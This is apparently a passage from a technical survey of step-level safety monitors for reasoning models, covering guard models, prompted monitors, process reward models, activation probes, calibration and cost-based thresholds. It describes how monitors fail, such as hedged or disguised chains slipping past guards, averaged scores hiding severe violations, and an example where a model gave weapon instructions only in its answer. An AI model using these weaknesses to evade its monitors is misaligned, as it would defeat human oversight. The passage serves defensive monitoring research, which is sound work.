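Fine-tuning helped more than choosing a stronger model. Llama-3.2-3B, a small model, reached a macro F1 of 0.64 after training on HarmThoughts. It chose the right label for 77% of sentences, not far below the estimated agreement between two people. The comparison is loose because the model was trained and tested on Claude's labels, so it may partly have learned Claude's labelling habits. Still, the result suggests that much of the earlier failure came from the detectors rather than from the sentences being hard to label.

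Kakkar and colleagues list as a limitation that their detectors judged each sentence independently, and they expect context to help. The limitation is less severe for the activation-based detectors, because the researchers ran the prompt and the whole chain through the model before extracting a sentence's activations, which could therefore carry information from earlier text.

The fall to 0.25–0.50 is less serious for a monitor that only has to stop or continue, because confusing two ways of carrying out harm doesn't change its decision. Confusing labels on opposite sides of the harmful/safe divide, such as Risk Acknowledgement and Performative Safety, can change it. Performative Safety makes up just 1.2% of sentences, so a detector could mislabel most of them with little effect on its harmful-against-safe score.

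The dataset also shows that a monitor may get little warning. In 70% of the chains that carried out harm, the five sentences before the first step that did so contained neither a safety concern nor an attempt to justify helping. The dataset can't be used to measure a false positive rate for ordinary requests, because every chain in it is at least partly harmful.

### Labels for whole chains in TRACE

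TRACE, the August 2026 benchmark from Wu and colleagues, includes ordinary requests, and 43% of its 1,993 English and Chinese prompts are safe. Two safety-trained models and two copies edited to suppress refusals produced 5,000 usable pairs of chains and answers. The prompt, chain and answer each have their own label, and 46% of the chains are unsafe.

The 18 guard models' average F1 score was 4.22 points lower on chains than on answers, but the gap varied widely:

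| Guard model | Answers | Chains | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaGuard-4 | 62.92% | 50.73% | 12.19 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 83.64% | 75.73% | 7.91 |
| YuFeng-XGuard-8B | 86.11% | 84.26% | 1.85 |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 50.38% | 53.92% | −3.54 |

Fourteen guards did worse on chains and four did slightly better, though not all four did well. With 46% of chains unsafe, a guard that flagged every chain would have an F1 score of about 63%. Six of the 18 guards scored below that, including ShieldGemma-2B.

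Qwen3Guard-8B and YuFeng-XGuard-8B are useful to compare because both started from the base model Qwen3-8B. YuFeng-XGuard-8B was trained on 2.80 million examples and Qwen3Guard-8B on 1.19 million. Wu and colleagues caution that differences in data quality and training methods could also explain the results. Either way, better training seems able to fix much of the difficulty with reasoning chains.

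A guard can label a chain correctly without finding the unsafe passage. Wu and colleagues compared guards' explanations with the passages that justified the labels, and the best overlap on chains, measured as an F1 score over words, was 14.88%. An explanation in the guard's own words scores badly on this measure even if it identifies the right passage. Still, a guard with good results on whole chains may not work as a step monitor.

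### Weak scorers and disputed steps

A score in the uncertain band can mean that the scorer isn't good enough. The step may be clearly safe to a careful reader but contain a word or an odd phrase that the scorer handles badly. Using a stronger model or trying a few rewordings may give the right verdict.

Other steps are uncertain because careful people disagree about them. One of the human-labelled chains in HarmThoughts responds to a question about infecting someone with a sexually transmitted disease without their knowledge. An early sentence says that these diseases can be serious. Annotators labelled it Domain Knowledge Elicitation, which is in the harmful group, although the same sentence could appear in a health leaflet. People may call it harmful if they judge it as part of an answer to a harmful question, but they will find nothing dangerous if they look only at its content.

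If four annotators split evenly over a step like this, a scorer that perfectly predicted the share of people who would call it safe would give it 0.5. That is in the middle of the shed monitor's uncertain band, and improving the scorer would not change it. Rewording the step should produce more scores near 0.5. A larger model might return a confident 0.9, but that score would reflect only one side of the disagreement. A second check can correct a weak scorer, but the operator has to decide what counts as unsafe in a disputed case.

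The legal warning is different because later text will settle how to label it. If the monitor can wait a few sentences, it may get a clear answer, but it risks letting harmful text through in the meantime.

Some disagreement between labellers comes from the labelling scheme, so changing the scheme could reduce it. In *MR-Align* (2025), two people labelled the function of 775 reasoning steps, giving each step one or two labels. They chose identical labels for about 51% of steps, but for about 83%, one person's labels included all of the other's. These weren't safety labels, but the result suggests that forcing people to choose one label creates some disagreement by itself.

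Discussion can resolve other disagreements. Three experts labelled data for *GuardTrace-VL* (2025), which covers reasoning about images and text, as "safe", "potentially harmful" or "harmful". For a set of cases where all three had first chosen different labels, the paper reports a Fleiss' kappa of 0.74. Three-way splits can't produce a positive kappa, so this figure must come from a later round of labelling, presumably after the experts had compared their interpretations.

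Some of this convergence comes only from convention. Kakkar and colleagues, for instance, instructed Claude to always label openings such as "Okay, so I need to figure out..." as Intent Assessment. This rule makes the labels consistent without making the sentences any clearer, and another team could reasonably choose a different rule.

People also disagree when they rate whole chains. In the study of leaks and escapes, Li and colleagues had three people rate the severity of 80 examples from 1 to 5, and pairs of raters gave the same rating to 80.9% of chains. People and model judges agreed slightly less on whether chains were unsafe (kappa 0.708) than on whether answers were (kappa 0.741). The researchers attribute this to chains being longer and noisier, though with 80 examples a difference that small could be due to chance.

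An operator can find out which problem is bigger by having several people independently label a sample of steps from the uncertain band. If the labellers mostly agree with one another, a better second check is worth paying for. If they don't, the money is better spent on clearer rules.

Published benchmarks make disputed steps hard to study. HarmThoughts and TRACE decide labels by majority vote, which hides whether the vote was narrow or unanimous. *StepSafe* sets aside steps when no defensible label can be found. Such data contains few steps marked as disputed, so a second check tested on it will probably appear to resolve more of the uncertain band than it would in real use.

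## How a step gets its safety score

Whether a step falls in the uncertain band depends on the scorer as well as the step. The main kinds of scorer take different inputs, and their scores don't all measure the same thing.

| Scorer | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Guard model | Text, judged under a policy learned in training | The probability of the word "safe" relative to "unsafe" |
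| Prompted language model | Text, plus instructions that the operator writes | A written verdict, sometimes with a confidence figure |
| Process reward model | The question and the steps so far | One or more scores for each step |
| Activation probe | The reasoning model's internal activations | A probability from a small classifier |

An operator can also combine several scorers, as Pan and colleagues do with their weighted sum.

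### Guard models

A guard model is a language model, so it gives its verdict as a word, which is enough for some purposes. For example, *THINKSAFE* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned reasoning models on their own responses, discarding any that the guard model Llama-Guard-3-8B didn't classify as safe.

An uncertain band needs a number, and the operator can get one from the probabilities that the guard gives to possible next words. *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification* (2026), a study of how the wording of a prompt shifts such scores, keeps only the two labels and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1. On a scale where 1 is safe, that gives:

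safety score = P("safe") / (P("safe") + P("unsafe"))

Suppose a guard receives step 2 of the shed chain, about the hinge screws. It gives "safe" a probability of 0.522, "unsafe" 0.378, and the remaining 0.100 to everything else in its vocabulary. The score is 0.522 / (0.522 + 0.378) = 0.58.

Rescaling discards the probability that the guard gave to other words. A guard that gave "safe" 0.0058 and "unsafe" 0.0042 would also produce a score of 0.58, even though it was almost certain to write something else, such as a refusal to process the text. The study therefore also keeps the original probabilities for a control experiment. A step monitor could keep them too, and treat the score as missing when the combined probability of "safe" and "unsafe" is very low.

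Some labels span more than one token. If a guard's vocabulary splits "unsafe" into "un" and "safe", the probability of "un" also covers words such as "unclear". *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) multiplies the probabilities of a label's tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it, then rescales the label probabilities to sum to 1. With 0.55 for "safe", 0.45 for "un", and 0.80 for "safe" after "un", the label "unsafe" gets 0.36 before rescaling, and the safety score is 0.60. Using "un" alone would give a score of 0.55.

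With single-token labels, the score depends only on the gap between two logits, the raw values a model computes for each token before turning them into probabilities. A gap of 0 gives a score of 0.50, and a gap of 3 in favour of "safe" gives 0.95. The shed monitor's band, from 0.40 to 0.70, covers gaps from about −0.4 to 0.85. A guard that usually produces large gaps will put few steps in that band, whether or not its verdicts are right.

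Developers can also train a guard to give a score at every token. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) uses responses marked with the point where the harm begins. It labels tokens before that point 0 (safe) and all later ones 1 (unsafe). In responses that turn from safe to unsafe, tokens within 16 positions of the change count three to five times as much in training, because they determine when the guard reacts. A step monitor could use the score at the last token of each step. However, the guard is trained on responses, which rarely contain the false starts and reversals of a reasoning chain.

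### A guard trained on chains

ReasoningShield, from Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), is a guard model for reasoning chains, with versions of one billion and three billion parameters. The researchers collected 7,000 chains from four open-weight reasoning models. Three larger language models labelled each chain safe, potentially harmful or harmful, and human experts relabelled the chains on which all three disagreed.

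The researchers trained the guard in two stages, dividing the data by whether the labelling models agreed. The guard first learned to write an analysis and a verdict from about 4,000 chains with unanimous labels. For each of the other 3,000 or so, it received one analysis that reached the final label and one that didn't, and training made the correct one more likely relative to the other. The one-billion-parameter version reached an F1 score of 86.3% on chains after both stages, compared with 76.8% after only ordinary fine-tuning on the same amount of data. Disputed cases therefore seem useful for training if the guard gets a wrong analysis to compare with the right one.

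The test set has 2,200 chains with human labels. Four of the eight models that produced them are commercial, and their chains weren't in the training data. For the F1 scores below, both "potentially harmful" and "harmful" count as unsafe.

| Scorer | Open-weight models' chains | Commercial models' chains |
|---|---|---|
| LlamaGuard-4 | 56.2% | 33.7% |
| MD-Judge | 80.1% | 66.0% |
| GPT-4o with LlamaGuard-3's prompt | 76.0% | 65.6% |
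| GPT-4o with ReasoningShield's prompt | 87.8% | 80.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B with ReasoningShield's prompt | 89.0% | 82.5% |
| ReasoningShield-3B | 91.8% | 81.4% |

The paper emphasises ReasoningShield's 35.6-point lead over LlamaGuard-4 on the open-weight models' chains, but its lead over MD-Judge, a stronger existing guard, is 11.7 points. GPT-4o gained 11.8 points just from a prompt that explained the new labelling rules, so a good part of ReasoningShield's advantage over general guards probably comes from learning this particular test's rules. A prompt isn't a dependable substitute, though, because the same prompt reduced Gemma-3's score from 81.6% to 73.7% on the open-weight models' chains and from 74.4% to 51.3% on the other models' chains.

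GuardReasoner is a closer comparison because its smaller versions start from the same base models as ReasoningShield and go through the same two kinds of training. They train on prompts and answers instead of chains. At three billion parameters, GuardReasoner averaged 80.0% and ReasoningShield 89.6%. Training on chains seems to help, though the labelling rules may also explain part of the gap.

ReasoningShield-3B is least accurate on potentially harmful chains. It labeled 81.7% of them correctly, compared with 98.9% of harmful chains and 89.6% of safe ones. Hedges such as "theoretically speaking" sometimes led it to label a risky chain as safe. When the researchers repeated the training with Qwen2.5 models of different sizes, accuracy on potentially harmful chains rose from 65.4% at 0.5 billion parameters to 81.2% at 7 billion, but only to 83.7% at 32 billion.

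Another test used 100 risky chains, each disguised in five ways, for example with slang, random characters or a scholarly tone. The paper reports F1 scores of 93.2% for ReasoningShield-3B and 50.0% for LlamaGuard-4. Every chain in the test was unsafe, so F1 depends only on the share each guard caught, which was 87.3% and 33.3% respectively, and a guard that flagged everything would have scored 100%.

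ReasoningShield writes an analysis of a finished chain before labeling it. A version built on a three-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model took about 13 seconds per chain, which would be too slow to repeat at every step. The analysis can help a person find the problem. Human reviewers checked the analyses of 120 risky chains and found that 89.2% pointed to at least one passage that supported the correct label.

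Li, Wang and colleagues also tested a method closer to step monitoring. They cut 200 chains into 100-token windows, ran ordinary guards on each window, and counted a chain as unsafe if the guard flagged any window. LlamaGuard-4's F1 score rose from 50.7% to 76.7%, and WildGuard's from 63.9% to 85.3%. These guards could evidently recognise much of the harmful reasoning when it wasn't surrounded by a long chain. Splitting the chains by meaning instead of length might help further. ReasoningShield-3B still scored highest, at 92.5%, with a single pass over each whole chain, perhaps because a guard that processes one window at a time can't connect a plan with its purpose.

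Text alone is sometimes not enough to judge whether a chain is safe. In an example from *GuardTrace-VL*, a chain explains how to get past a lock, and only the user's photo shows that the lock is on a restricted electrical distribution box. The paper's guard processes the image, question, chain and answer together, and reached an F1 score of 93.1% on unsafe reasoning. Because it needs the answer, it can check a response before the user receives it but can't stop a chain partway through.

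### Prompted language models

An operator without training data can describe the problem to a general-purpose language model and ask it to judge each step. The best-documented example is the Reasoning Safety Monitor from Wang and colleagues, which looks for faulty and hijacked reasoning rather than harmful content. Its prompt describes six types of error. The table gives an example of each from the problem about Natalia's clips, and shows how often the monitor and the best process reward model found the first bad step.

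| Error type | Example | Monitor | Process reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misinterpretation | Takes "half as many" to mean twice as many | 92% | 78% |
| Logical fallacy | Halves the total because sales halved | 77% | 58% |
| Calculation error | Adds 48 and 24 to make 62 | 95% | 84% |
| Reasoning loop | Keeps rechecking the same division | 97% | 92% |
| Goal deviation | Drifts off into the history of the paper clip | 97% | 88% |
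| Premature conclusion | Gives an answer with no reasoning | 94% | 46% |
| Overall | | 92.00% | 74.33% |

The benchmark has 600 chains, with 100 from each of two collections of ordinary mistakes and 100 for each of four kinds of attack. Three PhD students marked the first bad step in each chain and agreed closely on its position (Fleiss' kappa 0.89).

Both overall figures equal the unweighted average of the six rates above them, so each error type counts equally regardless of how common it is. In the collections of ordinary mistakes, logical fallacies and calculation errors were the most frequent types. The monitor is least reliable at detecting logical fallacies, so its accuracy would probably be somewhat below 92% on chains that nobody has attacked.

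The comparison favours the monitor in some ways. The process reward model was trained on maths solutions, whereas many of the test chains concern other subjects. The model also gives each step a number, which the researchers converted into a yes-or-no verdict with a threshold, and another threshold might have given a different result. It was especially poor at detecting premature conclusions, which is understandable because they contain almost nothing to score.

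Because the monitor receives the question and all the steps so far, it can detect that a chain has drifted from its goal, which no single step would reveal. But its input grows with each step. In a chain of 20 equally long steps, the monitor processes 210 steps' worth of text, compared with 20 for a scorer that reads each step alone. Caching earlier text can avoid much of this repeated processing. The monitor also runs in parallel with the reasoning model, and Wang and colleagues measured only 4% extra delay during one attack.

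Two rules in the prompt are meant to prevent false alarms. The monitor must judge only the newest step, and it mustn't flag guesses or questions such as "Maybe X is true". Without the second rule, a monitor could interrupt a model for considering a wrong idea that the model was about to reject. A content monitor can't adopt that rule unchanged, because a dangerous method is just as dangerous when the model presents it as a guess.

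To test the list of error types, the researchers removed it from the prompt and asked four models simply to find any error.

| Model used as monitor | With error types | Without them | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 92.00% | 59.33% | 32.67 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 81.00% | 54.83% | 26.17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 89.67% | 73.00% | 16.67 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 90.33% | 88.83% | 1.50 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the list gives the monitor essential guidance. That is true of three of the models, but Qwen3.5-35B-A3B performed almost as well without it. The list may help by defining what counts as an error. A digression about paper clips contains no false statement, so a model without the list might reasonably not flag it. Breaking the ablation down by error type would have tested this explanation, but the paper doesn't do so. Because the list's effect differs so much between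 models, an operator who changes the underlying model has to test the prompt again.

The monitor gives a yes-or-no error flag, the error type, a confidence from 0 to 1, a quotation of the faulty text and a short explanation. Only the flag can stop a chain, so an error flagged with 0.51 confidence halts the reasoning model just as one flagged with 0.99 does.

The confidence figure describes the verdict, so 0.9 means "almost certainly fine" when the flag is off and "almost certainly wrong" when it is on. To turn it into a safety score, an operator could keep the figure when the flag is off and subtract it from 1 when the flag is on, so an "error" with a confidence of 0.7 would score 0.3. An operator could also use the figure to create an uncertain band, but Wang and colleagues don't test whether low confidence goes with wrong verdicts, and without that information there is little reason to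 base a second check on it.

When the target is harmful content, prompted models also sometimes refuse to process the text, as they did in Kakkar and colleagues' tests.

### Process reward models

Developers originally used process reward models to train models to solve maths problems and to choose among several attempted solutions. These reward models already score every step, as a step monitor must, but they may give a dangerous plan high scores if its logic is sound.

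*AURA* (Adak, Chatterjee et al., 2025) deals with this by scoring coherence and safety separately. It focuses on advice that is harmful because of the situation. In its main example, an AI assistant suggests that a user who is driving reply immediately to a friend's text. The suggestion contains no dangerous information for a content filter to flag.

The process reward model receives a description of the situation, the question, the earlier steps and the current step. It gives one label for whether the current step follows from the earlier ones and another for whether it relies on an action that would be unsafe in the situation. GPT-4o provided the training labels, and a second model helped filter out unreliable ones.

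| Scorer | F1 for coherence | F1 for safety |
|---|---|---|
| Four general process reward models | 0.58–0.68 | 0.32–0.37 |
| Beaver-7B-v3.0-cost, trained on human safety preferences | – | 0.65 |
| AURA | 0.88 | 0.82 |

The general models did badly on safety, but nobody had trained them to detect it. The test set has equal numbers of positive and negative labels, so if the F1 score refers to unsafe steps, a scorer that flagged every step would get 0.67, which is higher than every score in the table except AURA's. The comparison therefore shows that existing models can't do this job, but it is weak evidence of how good AURA is. AURA's test labels also come from GPT-4o, so its score measures agreement with GPT-4o rather than with people.

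Using only the coherence score reduced the F1 score for safety from 0.82 to 0.74. Using only the safety score reduced the F1 score for safety from 0.82 to 0.81 and the F1 score for coherence from 0.88 to 0.85, so the coherence score adds very little if an operator only wants to detect danger.

AURA's accuracy varied with a step's position. Each chain had seven steps, and the F1 score for safety was 0.94 on the first step and 0.93 on the last, but only about 0.73 to 0.76 on steps two to four. This is a problem for a live monitor, which is most useful when it can act before the chain ends. Adak and colleagues also found that AURA often missed risks that a step only implied. For example, it passed a step about hiking on exposed ridges in a thunderstorm. Error rates were highest, at over 28%, for questions involving physical harm to people.

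AURA generates up to eight candidate chains and uses its scores to choose one, rather than to stop a chain. It adds the two scores for each step, averages the totals over the chain, and chooses the candidate with the highest average. The published formulas contain a contradiction. In the training labels, 1 means that a step has an error, so choosing the highest average would select the worst chain. AURA did make responses safer in the experiments, so the code presumably reverses the scale.

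Even with the scale reversed, adding the scores can rank a dangerous chain above a harmless one. Suppose each step earns one point for being coherent and one for being safe. A seven-step chain with one dangerous step and no other faults earns 13 of 14 points, while a harmless seven-step chain with two incoherent steps earns 12. AURA's rule would choose the dangerous chain. Keeping the safety scores separate until the end, and rejecting any chain with a step whose safety score is below some limit, would avoid this.

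### Activation probes

A reasoning model computes thousands of numbers, called activations, for every token it writes, and an activation probe uses them directly. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a weight learned in training, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. This takes almost no extra computation, because the reasoning model has already produced the activations. Kakkar and colleagues' activation-based detectors usually distinguished harmful sentences from safe ones but were less reliable at assigning the sixteen finer labels.

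An even simpler method compares distances. In *Chain of Risk*, Li, Hou and colleagues average the activations for safe examples and for unsafe examples. They score a new prompt by subtracting its distance to the unsafe average from its distance to the safe average. A prompt that is 5.0 from the safe average and 4.2 from the unsafe one scores 0.8, and a positive score means it is closer to the unsafe average. They do this separately for each of twenty safety principles.

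They use the result to decide which principles need a correction to the model's activations. On one model, correcting only the selected principles reduced the rate of unsafe output by 45 percentage points, while correcting all twenty reduced it by 5. The distances seem to be informative, but every published rate in this comparison is a multiple of 5%, which suggests a test with only about 20 prompts. The method scores the prompt before any reasoning starts, and the paper doesn't test it on separate steps. Chacón Menke and colleagues move closer to scoring separate steps by using their sentence labels to find directions in the activations that correspond to particular behaviours.

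Probes have done well at predicting from a model's reasoning whether its final answer will be safe. *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?* (2025) trained a linear probe on the activations from reasoning chains. The probe's F1 score was around 70%, compared with about 50% for classifiers that used the text. It also did better than human annotators and GPT-4.1 on a sample of 60 examples.

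This doesn't mean that a probe is better at finding harmful steps, because the study judges each flag by the final answer. If a chain describes a dangerous method and the model then refuses, a text classifier that correctly flags the chain is marked wrong. A service that hides its chains might accept this scoring, but one that displays them shouldn't.

*ProbGuard* (2026) defines its score as the probability that the text so far will lead to an unsafe full response. One way to estimate this is to have the model finish the response many times from the same point and calculate the fraction of results that are unsafe. For the legal warning that could come before either a refusal or harmful help, 14 harmful continuations out of 20 would give an estimate of 0.70, with a standard error of about 0.10. Generating 20 continuations at every step would take a lot of computation, so ProbGuard estimates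 the risk from the model's probabilities for possible next tokens.

A forecast can settle some cases that are unclear from the text so far, but it can also give a harmful step a low risk score if the model usually refuses afterwards. Before setting thresholds, an operator needs to know which kind of score a monitor provides.

A monitor's accuracy also depends on the reasoning model it monitors. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) gave models extra training intended to make their chains easier to monitor. On all three benchmarks in the study, two text monitors and a linear probe then became better at predicting from part of a chain whether the continuation would be safe. A monitor that is accurate on one reasoning model may therefore be less accurate on another.

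A probe needs access to the model's activations, which services for closed models don't normally provide. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) describes a probe that applies one fixed policy to one model. A new policy requires a new probe, and it is still unknown whether the method transfers to other deployed systems. The labels come from a language model, and the researchers left unlabelled passages out of both training and evaluation. If those passages were the hardest to classify, the probe would perform worse in practice than the results suggest.

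The evidence on long texts is mixed. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that probes perform poorly on long contexts and multi-turn conversations. In *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, the probe's F1 score stayed near 70% as chains grew longer, while the text classifiers got slightly worse. The difference may depend on whether the training data included texts of similar length, so an operator should test a probe on chains as long as those it will score.

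### Combining scores for many rules

A safety policy usually has more than one rule. The twenty principles that Li, Hou and colleagues use include physical harm, privacy, child safety, fraud and medical misinformation. The researchers give each chain and each answer a severity score on every principle, where 5 is the worst, and summarise the twenty scores with their mean and maximum.

Suppose one step describes how to hurt somebody. It scores 5 on physical harm and 1 on the other nineteen principles. Another step is slightly tactless and scores 2 on all twenty.

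| Step | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| One severe violation | 1.2 | 5 |
| Twenty minor concerns | 2.0 | 2 |

The tactless step has a worse mean than the dangerous one. The dangerous step's mean converts to 0.95 on the usual safety scale, where 1 is safe, so the shed monitor would let it pass without a second check. With the maximum instead, the score would be 0 and the monitor would stop the chain. The mean gets even less sensitive as the policy grows, because each extra rule that a step doesn't break lowers it.

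The same problem makes average results hard to interpret, because situations that are very different for an operator can produce the same average. The largest average gap between chains and answers, 0.0278 points for Gemini-Pro-3.1, could come from a tiny increase on every principle in every chain, or from a single principle going from 1 to 5 in about one chain in seven.

For this reason, the researchers use the maximum to identify serious cases. A chain or answer counts as unsafe if its maximum is at least 4, and leaks and escapes are cases where only one of the two is unsafe. In one escape, a user asked the model GLM-Z1-9B for recipes that could exist in the video game *Half-Life 2*. The chain discussed the game's setting and sorted the possible recipes into categories, and the answer then gave instructions for making weapons. No scorer could have found those instructions in the chain,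 because they appeared only in the answer.

Chains had the higher mean in all 15 models, but counts based on the maximum, which the paper gives for three of the models, show a different pattern. These counts come from about 2,000 held-out prompts from the same sources, before any correction to the models.

| Model | Unsafe chains | Unsafe answers |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 551 | 587 |
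| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 354 | 360 |
| MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | 237 | 212 |

Both DeepSeek models produced more unsafe answers than unsafe chains, so escapes outnumbered leaks. The same was true on about 2,000 prompts from other sources, where the smaller model produced 336 unsafe chains and 425 unsafe answers. These models' chains seem more dangerous than their answers when judged by the mean, but less dangerous when judged by the count of serious violations. The 7B model's gap on the held-out prompts is too small to mean much, but the other gaps are stronger evidence.

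Averaging across judges can also hide a violation. The researchers average the scores from their two language-model judges for each principle before taking the maximum. If one judge gives a step 5 for physical harm and the other gives it 2, the average is 3.5, below the threshold of 4. A step monitor could send such a step to a second check, since a large disagreement between judges makes the score doubtful.

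Taking the maximum can cause false alarms, because a single mistaken score is enough to flag a safe step. If each of twenty rules wrongly reached the threshold on 0.5% of safe steps, and the mistakes were independent, the monitor would flag about 9.5% of safe steps. The maximum also gives a 4 for cultural insensitivity the same weight as a 4 for child safety. An operator can instead set a separate threshold for each rule, so that a minor rule stops a chain only at a higher score.

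## Setting thresholds and the width of the uncertain band

A score leads to a decision only after an operator has chosen a threshold. Take 1,000 invented steps, 100 of them unsafe, with scores from a monitor like the one in the shed example:

| Safety score | Safe steps | Unsafe steps |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.40 | 12 | 48 |
| 0.40 to 0.70 | 60 | 40 |
| Above 0.70 | 828 | 12 |

If the monitor stops every step that scores below 0.40 and passes the rest, it misses 52 unsafe steps and raises 12 false alarms. Moving the threshold to 0.70 reduces the misses to 12 but increases the false alarms to 72. Every threshold involves this trade-off because safe and unsafe steps overlap in the middle range of scores, and only a better scorer could separate them.

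A second threshold lets the monitor postpone the decision in that middle range. If the 100 steps scoring between 0.40 and 0.70 each get a second check that makes no errors, 12 misses and 12 false alarms remain. These errors lie outside the band, so a wider band would catch some of them but require more checks.

### Deriving the band from costs

Suppose a miss carries a penalty of 100, a false alarm 10 and a check 1. Only the ratios matter. For the 1,000 steps above, a single threshold at 0.40 gives a total penalty of 5,320, and one at 0.70 gives 1,920. Using both thresholds gives 1,420. But checking all 1,000 steps would give only 1,000, so the band is too narrow for these penalties.

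The best limits can be found by comparing the expected loss from each action for one step. The probability *p* that the step is unsafe is 1 minus its safety score, if the scores are accurate. The step about hinge screws in the shed chain scored 0.58, so its *p* is 0.42.

| Action | Expected cost | Cost at *p* = 0.42 |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | 100*p* | 42 |
| Stop | 10(1 − *p*) | 5.8 |
| Check | 1 | 1 |

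Passing is cheapest when *p* is below 0.01, and stopping is cheapest when it is above 0.90. In between, the monitor should check. For any set of costs, the band is:

cost of check / cost of miss < *p* < 1 − cost of check / cost of false alarm

This is a version of Chow's reject rule, from 1950s research on character recognition. The rule lets a classifier decline to decide when every possible decision has a higher expected loss than declining.

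The band need not be centred on 0.5. If a check cost 5 instead of 1, the band would run from 0.05 to 0.50. Without a check, the best single threshold would be *p* = 0.091, where passing and stopping have the same expected cost. That cost is about 9.1, so if a check costs more, it is never worthwhile and the band disappears.

The band from 0.01 to 0.90 becomes 0.10 to 0.99 on the safety scale, so all four steps of the shed chain would go to the second check. The shed monitor's own band, from 0.40 to 0.70, would be right only if a miss were about 3.3 times as bad as having to run a check and a false alarm 2.5 times as bad. Those ratios are strangely low for a safety system, unless the check is very slow or involves a person. SFCoT's band can't be tested this way because the paper doesn't report its thresholds.

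### When the second check makes mistakes

A real check sometimes passes unsafe steps and stops safe ones. Let *m* be its false negative rate and *f* its false positive rate. With the same costs, checking a step now has an expected cost of 1 + 100*mp* + 10*f*(1 − *p*). Comparing this with the cost of passing and the cost of stopping gives new limits:

lower limit = (1 + 10*f*) / (100(1 − *m*) + 10*f*)

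upper limit = (10(1 − *f*) − 1) / (10(1 − *f*) + 100*m*)

| Check's error rate (*m* and *f*) | Band for *p* |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.010 to 0.900 |
| 10% | 0.022 to 0.421 |
| 20% | 0.037 to 0.250 |
| 30% | 0.055 to 0.162 |
| 40% | 0.078 to 0.109 |

The band narrows mostly at the unsafe end. If a step is 80% likely to be unsafe, stopping it has an expected loss of 2, while sending it to a check with a 10% error rate has an expected loss of 9.2, mostly because the check might let it through. With that check, the hinge step at 0.42 would only just fall within the band. Once the check is wrong about 45% of the time, having a band no longer reduces the expected loss.

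The formulas assume that the check is equally accurate at every score. But steps in the band are probably harder than average for the check too, so an operator who uses error rates from a general test set will tend to make the band too wide. It is better to measure the error rates on steps from the band.

### How accurate the probabilities are

The cost rule works only if the scores are calibrated, meaning that about 20% of steps with a *p* of 0.20 are unsafe. Researchers usually measure calibration with the expected calibration error. They sort predictions into bins by confidence, find the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share of correct predictions, and average the gaps, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin. For example, if a guard gets 80% of 90 predictions right at 95% confidence, and 60% of 10 predictions right at 60% confidence, its calibration error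 is 0.9 × 15% + 0.1 × 0% = 13.5%.

*On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) found errors of about this size or larger in nine guard models. Most of the plotted predictions for Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard had confidence above 90%, and more of those were wrong than that confidence implies. Even an accurate model could be poorly calibrated. On a set of jailbreak prompts, WildGuard had an F1 score of 92.8% and a calibration error of 34.9%.

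Two newer studies cover later guards. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) compared 12 existing guards with their own, LLaDA-Guard, on seven datasets. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) tested four guards and six general-purpose models on about 1,400 items, half of them harmful. Both studies used prompts, responses and other short texts, not reasoning steps. The table gives average calibration errors.

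| Guard | Liu and colleagues, prompts | Liu and colleagues, responses | Lek and colleagues | Hu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 16.1% | 24.0% | 9.5% | 15.5% |
| WildGuard | 14.4% | 18.8% | 10.9% | 9.2% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | – | – | 11.9% | 17.8% |
| Llama Guard 4 | – | – | 12.7% | – |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | – | – | 13.8% | – |
| LLaDA-Guard | – | – | 8.8% | – |

The columns use different data, so only comparisons within a column are fair. In the only column with the newer guards, Llama Guard 4 and Qwen3Guard-8B are less well calibrated than Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard. The averages also hide large differences between datasets. Qwen3Guard-8B's error was 3.2% on one set of responses and 26.9% on OpenAI's moderation prompts. An operator therefore has to measure calibration on steps from their own system.

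The usual correction is temperature scaling. It divides the gap between the logits for "unsafe" and "safe" by a constant, T, which the operator fits on labelled examples. A T above 1 pulls every probability towards 0.5. Hu fitted T for each of the six general-purpose models and got values from 2.7 to 9.0, so all six were overconfident. For Gemma-2-9B, a T of 6.2 reduced the calibration error from 16.9% to 3.7%.

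With a T of 6.2, that correction changes a raw *p* of 0.01 to 0.32 and a raw *p* of 0.90 to 0.59. An operator who applied the cost rule to Gemma's raw scores would intend to check steps whose probability of being unsafe is between 0.01 and 0.90, but would actually check only those between 0.32 and 0.59, so the monitor would pass steps with nearly a one-in-three chance of being unsafe.

Temperature scaling can also improve the calibration of guards. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) reports that it reduced one guard's calibration error from 4.3% to 1.5%. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) found that it improved the calibration of Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, and that training guards to be more robust to changes in wording improved calibration about as much.

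Even a well-fitted temperature may be wrong for live traffic. Hu fitted the temperatures on data in which half the items were harmful, but harmful items are much rarer in a real service. Suppose a monitor calibrated on such data gives the hinge step a *p* of 0.42. If only 1% of steps in live traffic are unsafe, and the scorer otherwise behaves the same, the odds shrink by a factor of 99 and *p* falls to 0.007. The step is then below the uncertain band, and the monitor should pass it without a check.

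The rarity of harm can also change which scorer is best. Hu compares models by their average cost per item, with no second check:

R = (1 − π) × false positive rate + π × λ × false negative rate

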